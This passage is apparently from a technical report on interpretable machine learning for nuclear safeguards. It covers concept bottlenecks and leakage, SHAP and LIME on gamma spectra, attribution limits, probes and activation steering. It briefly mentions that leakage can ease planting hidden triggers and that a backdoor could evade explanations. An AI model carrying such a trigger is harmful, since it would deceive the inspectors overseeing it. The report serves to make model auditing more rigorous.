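Van Omen and Morrow recommend screening large batches of spectra with the two models and having a specialist examine those that raise an alarm. An ordinary computer can run more than 50,000 spectra a second through the models. *Multilabel proportion prediction and out-of-distribution detection on gamma spectra*, a related study by Van Omen, Morrow and colleagues, is closer to safeguards because it deals with short-lived fission products from spent fuel. They estimated the proportions of 37 isotopes at once and applied their network to measurements from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Their method can flag new isotopes as well as familiar isotopes in unfamiliar proportions.

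An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason. In *The Development of a Feature-Driven Analytical Approach for Gamma-Ray Spectral Analysis*, Fjeldsted, Glodo and colleagues (2024) used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and worked out which parts of the spectrum the trees relied on. This let them report the gamma-ray energies associated with an unfamiliar source, which an inspector can look up in a table of isotopes. With only a mismatch score, the inspector wouldn't know what to look for.

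### Concept bottlenecks and the intervention test

A camera image has no reference spectra, but a developer can make a network describe the image in terms people understand before it decides. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived and tested this idea. The first part of the model gives a value to each item on a fixed list of named concepts, and the second part makes the decision from those values alone. At a fuel pond, the list might include "cask in view", "crane attached" and "moving towards the door", and the second part would decide whether a transfer is under way.

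Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and a set of bird photographs. One model graded the severity of arthritis in the X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had recorded ten concepts for each X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other model classified birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

Such a model allows an intervention test:

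1. The model assesses an image and reports its concept values and its decision.
2. A person who can see the image finds a wrong concept value and replaces it with the correct one.
3. The program recalculates the decision from the corrected values.

Suppose the pond model gives "crane attached" a value of 0.9 when the hook is plainly hanging free, and scores the event at 0.94. The inspector changes the value to 0. A loaded cask can't leave without the crane, so the score should fall below the threshold of 0.80. If it stays at 0.94, the decision doesn't depend on the crane in the way the inspector assumed. The inspector should write down the expected change before running the test, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

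On the X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from recorded values, whereas an inspector reading a dark image will sometimes change a value that was right. When Koh and colleagues replaced the decision stage with a simpler formula, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why. An inspectorate therefore can't infer from a supplier's accuracy figures how well a system responds to corrections, and has to run the intervention test itself.

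Interventions also help locate faults. In a later experiment on the same X-rays, the typical error was 0.44 when the model estimated all ten concepts from the image, and 0.16 when the decision stage received the true values, so most of the error came from reading the image. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out that errors in reading the image and errors in the decision stage need different remedies. A person can correct a misread concept, but a decision stage that produces the wrong result from correct concepts needs repair.

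### Information hidden in concept scores

The intervention test assumes that a concept's value carries information only about that concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues ran that later experiment, reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), and found that the value often carries other information too. They compared three training methods that Koh and colleagues had proposed. In independent training, the decision stage learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the finished concept stage's outputs. In joint training, both stages learn together to minimise errors in both the concepts and the decision.

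Margeloiu and colleagues then trained models with only one concept each. One fact about a knee, such as whether it has a bone spur, should not be enough to grade the arthritis well. If a model really decides from that fact alone, it should not do much better than a model given the fact's true value.

| Training | Typical error with one concept | With all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
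| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values supplied | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models did far better with one concept than they could have using only its true value, and nearly as well as with all ten concepts. They must have passed other information about the X-ray through the single number for that concept.

Researchers call this leakage. It is possible because the true answer to "is the crane attached?" is yes or no, while the model's value has many decimal places. When the crane is attached, a jointly trained model could learn to give 0.97 if the lamp is lit and 0.93 if it is off. An inspector would read both values as "yes" and mark the concept correct, but the decision stage could use the difference to decide by the lamp. Replacing the value with exactly 1 would remove this hidden signal and might make the decision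 worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting the concepts in a leaky model can reduce its accuracy, so a correction that makes decisions worse is a reason to suspect leakage.

Leakage can happen even when training goes as intended. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the listed concepts. If the image contains any hint of spread, training rewards the model for encoding that hint in one of the listed concepts. A doctor who corrected that concept would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning. The paper also cites research showing that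 leakage can make it easier to plant a hidden trigger, which matters more in safeguards than in most fields.

### Finding and preventing leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much a concept's value helps to predict the decision:

leakage = information that the model's value gives about the decision − information that the true value gives

They have a similar score for how much one concept's value reveals about another. In their experiments, the scores predicted well which models would respond properly to corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler measure, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest possible from the true concepts alone. If that limit is 90% and the model is right 94% of the time, at least 4 percentage points come from something other than the true concepts. A model that scores 88% may still leak, since other mistakes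 could offset what it gains from hidden information.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes what may be the most practical test for an inspectorate. The test uses concepts that have little or nothing to do with the task. Suppose the pond model also reports whether a ladder is in view, and ladders are equally common with and without transfers. Testers train a small classifier to predict transfers from the model's ladder values. If it succeeds, those values contain information about something besides the ladder. The test works even when every concept looks accurate, but testers need the exact values.

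The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two stages independently and round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the decision stage. Such a model cannot leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition. It can still recognise a concept by the wrong sign, such as the lamp instead of the crane, but testers can find this error with ordinary tests of the concept.

Other remedies are meant to keep more accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty during training for passing on more information than the concepts need. In its experiments, accuracy rose steadily as the testers corrected one group of concepts after another, as it should if the decision depends on the concepts. Concept embedding models take the opposite approach and describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. They often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but Parisini and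 colleagues attribute this to leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may be harder to interpret than the original design.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model scored 0.098, and an energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and decisions fit together, scored only 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it made its decision from the image rather than from its concepts. The comparison used one training run per design, and there is no settled way to measure leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their own measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to calculate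 it. An inspectorate should therefore ask for an intervention test along with any leakage score.

### The accuracy cost and the gain in testability

The cost of a bottleneck varies greatly between tasks. These are Koh and colleagues' results, before any corrections:

| Task | Ordinary network | Joint bottleneck | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, typical error in grade | 0.441 | 0.418 | 0.435 |
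| Birds, wrong species | 17.5% | 19.9% | 24.0% |
| Birds with changed backgrounds, wrong species | 62.7% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists grade arthritis from those same ten concepts. On birds, joint training reduced accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, but it is also the method most prone to leakage. An inspectorate that wanted the more trustworthy independent version would have to accept a 6.5-point loss, or 65 more errors per 1,000 images.

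The last row comes from a test much like the one with the lamp. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network had relied on the backgrounds and got almost two thirds of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got nearly half wrong. The bottleneck models did better because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept stage was trained on it against many backgrounds. At the pond, a bottleneck would help in this way only if the training images showed casks and cranes in varied lighting.

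Developers also need people to label every concept in the training images, but this work is manageable in safeguards. At a pond with 20 transfers a year, the small number of events limits the training data more than labeling does, and an inspector who is already examining a transfer can record ten facts about it in a few minutes. On the X-rays, one of the bottleneck models matched an ordinary network trained on all the data while using only about a quarter of it.

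An incomplete list of concepts is a harder problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs include a bypass that lets the decision stage use other information from the image, and that closing it can greatly reduce accuracy. Inspectors can probably write a nearly complete list for routine cask transfers, because the work follows a known procedure. But a state that wanted to divert fuel might use a container and a route not on the list. A bypass could help the model detect this, but Koh and colleagues warn that people can then no longer cleanly test the effect of a single concept.

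An inspectorate could instead run a strict bottleneck model and an ordinary network side by side and have an inspector review every event that either one flags. A transfer would go unflagged only if both models missed it, and the inspectorate could still test the bottleneck model concept by concept. However, the inspector would have more false alarms to review. If each model flagged 50 irrelevant movements in six months, the inspector would have between 50 and 100 to review, depending on how many both models flagged.

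## Explanations of single decisions

Developers have to build a concept bottleneck into a model from the start. Inspectors who already have an ordinary network can use attribution methods instead. For a camera image that scored 0.94, such a method might show that the pixels around the cask, or those around the lamp, contributed most to the score. These results are hard to check for photographs, because nobody can say in advance exactly which pixels a good model should use. They are easier to check for radiation data, because physics predicts which parts of a measurement identify each isotope.

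### What a model should use in a gamma spectrum

Physicists measure the energies in a gamma spectrum in kiloelectronvolts (keV). A ray that leaves all its energy in the detector adds to one of the peaks that identify an isotope, such as 662 keV for caesium-137 or 60 keV for americium-241. Many rays leave only part of their energy, which produces a broad slope of counts at energies below each peak. Natural radioactivity in soil and buildings adds a background, most of it at low energies.

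Shielding changes which peaks are visible, because lead and steel absorb low-energy rays much more strongly than high-energy ones. Unshielded weapons-grade plutonium has its most prominent peak at 60 keV, from the americium that builds up in it. That peak disappears behind shielding, so specialists look for a group of weaker peaks between about 350 and 400 keV. They can therefore list the peaks a model should use before they see any explanation of which ones it used.

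### Saliency, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map shows how much the score would change if one input value changed slightly. For a spectrum, the program works out

change in score ≈ sensitivity to one energy channel × small change in that channel's count

Measuring how sensitive a model's output is to each input takes a single calculation, but it requires access to the model's weights and shows only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model needs 100 counts in a peak to identify an isotope, and the peak contains 5,000. One count more or less makes no difference, so the sensitivity to that peak can be zero even though the decision depends on it.

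LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's scores. The program divides the spectrum into regions and masks a random selection of them, which means replacing their counts with something uninformative. It records the model's score, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and fits a simple sum to the results:

score ≈ constant + sum of the weights of all visible regions

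Trials that resemble the original spectrum count for more in the fit. A region gets a large weight if the score tended to be higher when that region was visible.

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, also masks regions, but it shares out the score by a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a team. Imagine starting with a fully masked spectrum and revealing the regions one at a time. Each region gets credit for the rise in the score when it appears. That rise may depend on what is already visible, so the rule averages it over every possible order:

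Shapley value of region i = sum, over every set S of other regions, of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ score(S plus i) − score(S) ]

Here M is the number of regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and score(S) is the model's score when only the regions in S are visible. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

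Shapley values always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with everything masked. If the fully masked image scores 0.05 and the real one 0.94, the values of all its regions total 0.89. Calculating the values exactly for 64 regions would require scoring about 18 billion billion combinations of shown and masked regions, so programs estimate them from a random sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP, a common version, fits a sum as LIME does, with a fixed rule for how much each trial counts.

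### Choosing a method for radiation data

In *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023) compared these three methods and a fourth, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from inside the network to mark important regions. Their network was designed to find radioactive sources in a city, not for safeguards, but it had to recognise several forms of uranium and plutonium. It sorted one-second spectra from simulated sodium iodide detectors into 25 categories, one for background and 24 for different kinds of source. They trained it on 20,000 spectra per category, and it had 674,315 adjustable weights.

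The results depended heavily on how a region was masked. For photographs, programs often fill a masked region with the average colour of the image. The equivalent for a spectrum would be its average count, but counts can vary more than a hundredfold between low and high energies. If the average is 100 counts per channel and a high-energy region normally holds two, the mask creates a large false peak, and the model reacts to that peak.

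Bandstra and colleagues instead filled each masked region with the typical shape of the background, scaled to the region's own total:

masked count in a channel = background count in that channel × (region's total count / background's total count in the region)

Suppose a region has four channels with 20, 80, 70 and 30 counts, or 200 in all, and the background there is usually 12, 11, 9 and 8, or 40 in all. The mask multiplies the background by five to give 60, 55, 45 and 40, which keeps the total at 200 but removes the peak. The researchers applied 20,000 random masks to each of two spectra, one of background and one containing iodine-131, and this method changed the model's scores least. That is good evidence that the masks add no false peaks, but it doesn't guarantee that they remove every real one. If a peak spans several regions, its extra counts remain in each of them.

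For caesium-137, all four methods marked the region around 662 keV. Their results differed for thallium-201, most of whose counts lie between 40 and 80 keV. Saliency marked regions throughout the spectrum, and Grad-CAM marked only the channels below 40 keV. LIME and SHAP both marked 60 to 80 keV, which is plausible because americium and plutonium also have strong features at 60 keV and below. The researchers could compare these results with the true source counts because a simulation records where every count came from.

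Bandstra and colleagues also discuss an earlier failure of saliency, reported by Gomez-Fernandez and colleagues in 2021. A saliency map for americium-241 showed nothing at the isotope's strong 60 keV line, although the model identified americium almost perfectly. Bandstra and colleagues suspect that the very high counts at low energies distort the gradients there. An inspector who trusted that map would have concluded that the model did not use the 60 keV line, the most obvious evidence of americium.

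Bandstra and colleagues recommend Kernel SHAP. Its results were nearly identical to LIME's, but LIME requires more choices, such as how to measure the distance between two spectra and how many regions to keep in the explanation. SHAP is therefore more convenient and gives a supplier fewer settings to adjust until the explanation looks right, but this isn't evidence that it is more accurate than LIME.

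### Shortcuts in isotope identification

Later studies have used SHAP to find out why a model confuses particular isotopes. *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (Lalor, Adams and Hagen, 2024) compared a model trained on only 64 real spectra with one that had first learned from simulations. In 2026, Lalor and colleagues compared a model trained only on simulations with one that had then adapted to real spectra. In both studies, the model trained on only one kind of data often relied on the wrong part of the spectrum.

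| Isotope | Marked in the narrowly trained model | Marked in the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 | 140.5 keV only | 140.5 and 739.5 keV |
| Plutonium-239 (2024 study) | 20 to 40 keV | 345, 375 and 413 keV |
| Potassium-40 | 32 keV | 1,460 keV |
| Uranium-233 | Peaks from uranium-232 contamination | 93 keV |

The peak at 140.5 keV comes from technetium-99m, which forms when molybdenum-99 decays. Hospitals also use technetium-99m on its own, so the peak doesn't show whether molybdenum-99 is present. The model often confused the two, and it falsely reported molybdenum in 2.0% of cases. In the potassium error, the model mistook a peak at 32 keV for X-rays from europium-152. That peak comes from the detector crystal itself, whatever the sample, so this error is closer to the one with the lamp at the fuel pond.

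These explanations are more convincing than a plausible picture alone because they fit the specific mistakes the models made. A model that used only a shared peak should confuse the isotopes that share it, and this one did. But the 2026 study shows only three example spectra and calls for a fuller analysis across all isotopes and types of shielding. It also masked regions by interpolating between their edges instead of using the background shape that Bandstra and colleagues preferred, so its values are not directly comparable with those of the earlier work.

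Another group at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gave its models a list of peak sizes instead of the whole spectrum. Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, used about 1,600 real spectra of various mixtures of 65 isotopes. Their best model and a commercial program both found about 96% of the isotopes present, but about 25% of the commercial program's identifications were wrong, compared with 2% of the model's.

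SHAP showed that an isotope's own strongest peak usually contributed most to a decision, but that the models also used peaks from other isotopes, which explained part of their advantage. For example, niobium-97 decays quickly and forms from zirconium-97, so a sample with niobium normally contains zirconium too. Using other isotopes' peaks also caused errors. In one sample, the models reported yttrium-93, which the analysts had not found, because strontium-91, zirconium-97 and sodium-24 were present. In another, a model missed niobium because the peak search had not detected the zirconium peak.

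Companion isotopes are a more relevant clue than a lamp, because many come from the same fission process. A state could still break the connection by chemically separating one element from the rest. An inspectorate that saw such explanations would want to test the model on separated samples, however accurate it was on average.

SHAP does not always give results that a physicist can interpret. In *SINAPSE*, Carreau, Matta and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of the flash each one produces in a liquid detector. A neutron's flash fades more slowly, and SHAP indeed marked the fading part, between 25 and 75 nanoseconds. It also marked the rising edge of gamma-ray flashes, a contribution the researchers describe as "not fully understood". They still conclude that physically meaningful features drive the model's decisions.

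That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, given the unexplained contribution. The agreement about the fading part is also less independent than it looks, because the researchers had labelled many of the training examples with a conventional method that measures how slowly the flash fades. A network that learned to copy those labels would have to use the same part of the signal.

### Two models with the same Shapley values

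A plot of Shapley values can be entirely correct and still leave out what an inspector needs to know. Consider two invented models that look for plutonium using one peak at 60 keV and another at 375 keV. The strict model needs both peaks, while the flexible model needs either one. These are all their possible scores:

| Visible peaks | Strict model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
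| 60 keV only | 0 | 1 |
| 375 keV only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that the sample shows both peaks, so both models detect plutonium. There are two orders in which to reveal the peaks. In the strict model, the peak that appears first adds nothing and the other adds 1. In the flexible model, the peak that appears first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each peak comes first in one of the two orders, so in either model

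Shapley value of each peak = (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5

The two plots are identical. But if steel shields the sample and absorbs the 60 keV rays, the flexible model still detects the plutonium from the peak at 375 keV, while the strict model's score falls to 0. LIME would not have revealed this difference either if it had given all four combinations equal weight, because each peak's fitted weight would again be 0.5.

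The strict model is not necessarily worse. Many smoke detectors contain americium-241, which has the same 60 keV peak, so the flexible model would misclassify them as plutonium. An inspectorate might accept those false alarms to detect shielded material, but it has to know which kind of model it has.

One more number separates the two cases:

interaction = score with both peaks − score with 60 keV only − score with 375 keV only + score with neither

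This value is 1 for the strict model and −1 for the flexible one. A positive value means that the two peaks add more together than they do separately, and a negative value means that one can substitute for the other. A program can calculate the value for any pair of regions, but 64 regions make 2,016 pairs, and a model may also combine three or more regions. For a question about shielding, removing the 60 keV peak from the recorded spectrum and running the model again is simpler than calculating these values.

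### Tests of the explanations themselves

An attribution map can look sensible even when it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until the networks could no longer recognise anything. A map that describes how a network decides should then change completely. Ordinary gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps mostly traced the edges of objects, as a simple edge-detection filter would.

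An inspector might find such a map persuasive, even though it would show a neat outline of the cask whether the model had used the cask or the lamp. An inspectorate with access to the weights can run the same check on any explanation tool it is offered, and should reject a tool that fails.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily score well on it, since a map of random noise also changes when the weights do. They warned against using the check as the main reason to choose or discard a method. The check can reveal that a map ignores the model, but a tool that passes may still mark the wrong region.

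*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better calculation cannot remove. The theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input feature, the method treats each effect on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

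Suppose an inspector uses such attributions to decide whether a model's score would change if the lamp became slightly brighter. Let the sensitivity be the chance of catching a model that reacts to the lamp, and the specificity the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each for the most difficult model of its kind. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the inspector is not guaranteed to do better than chance. The result holds for any family of models flexible enough to bend in a few places, including most neural networks.

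An invented model with a single input shows how attributions can fail in this way. The input is the lamp's brightness, from 0 to 1. The reference images contain every brightness equally often, and the lamp is now at 0.5. A model that ignores the lamp always gives a score of 0.5, while a model that copies the lamp gives the brightness itself as its score. With only one input, completeness leaves no choice about the attribution. For both models it is

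score now − average score on the reference images = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

Turning the lamp up to 0.6 doesn't change the score of the model that ignores it, but raises the other model's score to 0.6. The attribution is zero in both cases because it compares the current state with a distant average, whereas the inspector asked about a small change from the current state. A model may therefore depend on an input whose attribution is zero, and increasing an input with a positive attribution may not raise the score.

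Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether this happens with networks that people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the real effect with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests were severe because they treated single pixels as inputs, whereas an inspector cares about the whole lamp, but the theorem also covers groups of inputs.

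This is compatible with Bandstra and colleagues' finding that SHAP was better than saliency, because the two groups asked different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient is always reliable if the change is small enough. An inspector looking at a spectrum usually wants to know what would happen if a whole peak vanished, which is closer to what masking does. Selbæk and Hammer's finding that SHAP attributions can predict outcomes nearly as well as the model itself is also compatible with the theorem. The finding describes average success over ordinary cases, while the theorem concerns what an attribution can guarantee about one model.

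Attributions can still be correct despite the theorem. They usually are for a model that only adds up weighted inputs, and other knowledge about a model can narrow the possibilities. Bilodeau and colleagues still recommend the more direct approach of stating the question precisely and running the model many times. For the lamp, that means showing the model 20 versions of one image, each with a different lamp brightness, and recording the scores. An inspectorate that can run the model can do this in seconds, although the artificial images may differ from what the camera would record.

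According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when inputs always vary together, as the peaks of one isotope do, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every input in order, not that the values add up. Suppose an inspectorate trains a plutonium model twice on the same data. The two versions are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on the 375 keV peak and the other mainly on the 413 keV peak. A ranking that is faithful to each version changes between them, so it is not stable. A ranking that puts the same peak first for both versions is not faithful to one of them, and a ranking that treats the peaks as equal is not complete.

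The proof takes four lines, and its main assumption is that equally good models can differ in this way, which they often do. A different ranking after retraining is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering or a fault. An inspectorate can avoid much of the problem by treating all the peaks of one isotope as a single region. The explanation then shows how much the peaks contributed as a group, without ranking them individually.

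### From the right peak to a reliable model

A supplier might show an inspectorate a SHAP plot in which the strongest mark is on a plutonium peak, and argue that the model therefore works properly. That conclusion requires, first, that the plot describe the model correctly. The sanity check and a sensible way of masking make this more likely, and the inspectorate can test it for that spectrum by removing the peak and seeing whether the score falls.

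The marked peak also has to distinguish the isotope from others. In the molybdenum case, the plot marked a peak that molybdenum samples do produce, so a reviewer who checked only that would have approved the model. The reviewer also has to check what else could have produced the same peak. Even a peak unique to the isotope may not be enough on its own, as the strict model shows.

Each plot explains the decision on one spectrum, and suppliers can choose which plots to show. Most of Bandstra and colleagues' examples are spectra that their network identified correctly, which is reasonable for comparing explanation methods but not for judging the network. An inspectorate should therefore choose the spectra itself, at random and separately for shielded and unshielded samples. If the plots for 59 randomly chosen spectra all mark an expected peak, the formula for known events supports the claim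 that fewer than 5% of such spectra would give a plot that doesn't.

A network can use the right peak and still give the wrong answer. Emmons and colleagues describe a sample in which a network gave the most weight to the correct peak for cerium-143 but missed the isotope, because the peak was small and the score stayed below the threshold of 0.4. They note that SHAP explains only why a score differs from the average and takes no account of the correct answer. Bandstra and colleagues produced sensible-looking explanation plots for a network that was right on only 30.9% of test spectra. They had deliberately made the test hard, and guessing would have scored 4%, but that accuracy is still too low for an inspectorate to rely on.

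The supplier's plot therefore can't replace a test on known events. It also doesn't show that nobody has altered the software, because a hidden trigger that reacts to one unusual spectrum doesn't affect the explanation of an ordinary one.

### Finding a shortcut and judging an alarm

Explanations are more useful where someone can check what they suggest. At the fuel pond, an inspector has to suspect that the model depends on the lamp before thinking to film a transfer with the lamp off. Attributions that mark the lamp in one transfer after another give the inspector a reason to suspect this, and the filmed test then shows whether it is true. If it isn't, the inspector has run one unnecessary test.

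Explanations are much less reliable for ruling out a fault in a model. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on artificial clues added to images, such as a visible tag or a blurred background. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the clue to someone who didn't know what it was. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for clues that were hard to see, such as the blur. Some attribution maps also pointed to a clue that the model was not using.

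Blur is a worrying case for surveillance. If a camera vibrates slightly whenever the crane runs, every image of a transfer will be a little less sharp. A model could learn to recognise the blur, and an attribution map might then mark the cask, the floor and the wall, since all are blurred. An inspector would probably notice only the mark on the cask. Testers would have to think of such a clue and vary it on purpose to find it, for example by sharpening the images.

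The other good use is judging an alarm that the model has already raised, when the inspector mainly needs to know where to look. Bandstra and colleagues describe a spectrum that their network identified as iodine-131 with 88.5% confidence and barium-133 with 9.0%. The strongest peak of iodine-131, at 364 keV, is too close to that of barium-133, at 356 keV, for the detector to separate them. Ordinary SHAP plots marked this same region for both isotopes, so the plots did not help to choose between them.

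The researchers therefore devised a contrast between the two explanations:

contrast = k × (attributions for iodine) − (attributions for barium)

They choose the factor k so that the iodine attributions match the barium attributions as closely as possible. Subtracting one set from the other then cancels what the two explanations share. In the example, the contrast marked the region from 250 to 300 keV in favour of barium and the region from 600 to 650 keV in favour of iodine, which has a peak at 637 keV that barium lacks. An inspector can look for that peak in the measured spectrum, and this check is valid even if the explanation misdescribes the network.

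The method can also help explain a wrong answer. The network once identified xenon-133 as thallium-201 with 84.3% confidence, and the contrast showed that the spectrum had fewer counts between 90 and 100 keV than the network associated with xenon. The researchers think that shielding had changed the spectrum, and they suggest collecting more training data from shielded sources. In safeguards, the method would also help the operator, who could answer a question about one peak more easily than a question about a score.

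These explanations all start from an alarm or a known mistake. A program can calculate Shapley values just as easily for an event that the software scored 0.30 and set aside, and they might show that a dark patch had hidden half the cask. But an inspector has no particular reason to ask about that event at a site where the software has set aside 689 events in six months.

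## Internal signals and written reasoning

To score an event 0.30, a camera model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called its internal activity. Some of them may show that a container stood open even though the final decision took no account of it. Researchers have developed several ways to read these numbers, and language models, which produce text, can also write out their reasoning. No inspectorate is known to have used any of these methods. The evidence on them comes mainly from language models, and much of it from companies examining their own products.

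### Training a probe

Unlike a concept bottleneck, a probe works on a finished network. Suppose an inspectorate wants to know whether its camera network registers that a container is open. Testers collect 400 images, half of them showing an open container and half a closed one. They run the images through the network without changing it and record the numbers in one inner layer, say 500 per image. Then they train a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers alone:

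t = constant + sum over the 500 numbers of (number × probe weight)

A formula then converts the probe's total into a reading between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means "open" and a value near 0 means "closed".

A probe with 500 weights can almost always separate 400 images perfectly, even if the labels are random, because it has more weights than there are images. A perfect result on the training images is therefore uninformative, and testers have to try the probe on new events. If it is right for 95% of those, where guessing would give 50%, the layer contains information about whether the container is open or about something that accompanies an open container. That could again be a lit lamp, so the new events should include open containers in the dark and closed ones under the lamp.

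If a probe passes these tests, the inspectorate could run it on all 689 events that the software sets aside and have an inspector review those with a high "open" reading. This would be most useful where the network registers the open container but that information doesn't affect its decision. It would not help if the image was so dark that the network never registered the container.

### Changing the signal

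A network often holds information that it does not use. For instance, the general vision model inside Euratom's camera-review tool summarises whatever is in a picture, but the small classifier on top may use only a little of that summary.

Imagine an inner layer with just two numbers. The first is 1 when the container is open and 0 when it is closed, and the second is 1 when the crane is moving and 0 when it is still. The last layer computes

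t = 0 × (container number) + 5.5 × (crane number) − 2.75

and turns t into a score with the same formula as the probe. The score is 0.94 when the crane moves and 0.06 when it doesn't, whatever the container does. A probe could read "container open" from this layer without a single mistake, and a supplier could truthfully report that. But the decision depends only on the crane.

To find out whether a decision uses a signal, testers have to change the signal and see what happens to the output. In a real network the signal is usually spread over many numbers, so they shift all of them in proportion to the probe's weights:

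new activity = old activity + k × probe weights

k = (wanted t − current t) / (sum of the squared probe weights)

With two weights of 3 and 4, moving t from 5 to −5 requires k = −10/25, or −0.4, so the two numbers change by −1.2 and −1.6. The probe's output is now "closed", although the image still shows an open container. The testers then run the remaining layers on the altered numbers. If the score falls from 0.94 to 0.40, and an equally large shift in a random direction leaves it at 0.93, the decision evidently uses something that the probe detects.

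A score that stays at 0.94 is harder to interpret. The decision may ignore the container, or the network may hold a second copy of the information that the shift did not change. A fall in the score can also mislead if the probe has learned to detect the lamp instead of the container, which is another reason to test the probe first.

An experiment on Claude, Anthropic's language model, shows that information can be present inside a model without being used. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read the model's inner layers with a method they call the Jacobian lens. The lens is based on how a layer's activity affects the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. It can then rank the words that the layer's activity favours at a given point in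 a new text.

The researchers gave the model four kinds of task with Spanish passages that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all four. They then swapped the signal for "Spanish" with the signal for "French".

| Task | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Name the language | Answer changed to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
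| Continue the passage | None; the model went on in fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | None; the model still noticed a French sentence |

The experiment used only eight passages, but the first two kinds of task changed on nearly every trial and the other two hardly changed at all. An inspector who had only read the signal would have concluded that it mattered equally in all four.

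Failing to find a signal is weak evidence that a network lacks the information. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had been tracking the length all along in a form the lens could not detect.

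Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a probe's signal affects an answer. They built probes for the unspoken step in 90 questions, such as a country the model had to work out before answering. They split each probe into a part that matched the lens's words and a remainder. The matching part made up about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it alone produced the predicted new answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading into the matching part. Most of what these probes picked up therefore had little to do with the answer.

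### Tracing a mechanism inside a language model

A probe tests for one thing that the tester chose beforehand. Researchers who trace mechanisms try to find the whole chain of steps from input to output. The main obstacle is that a single unit in a language model is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so a list of active units explains very little.

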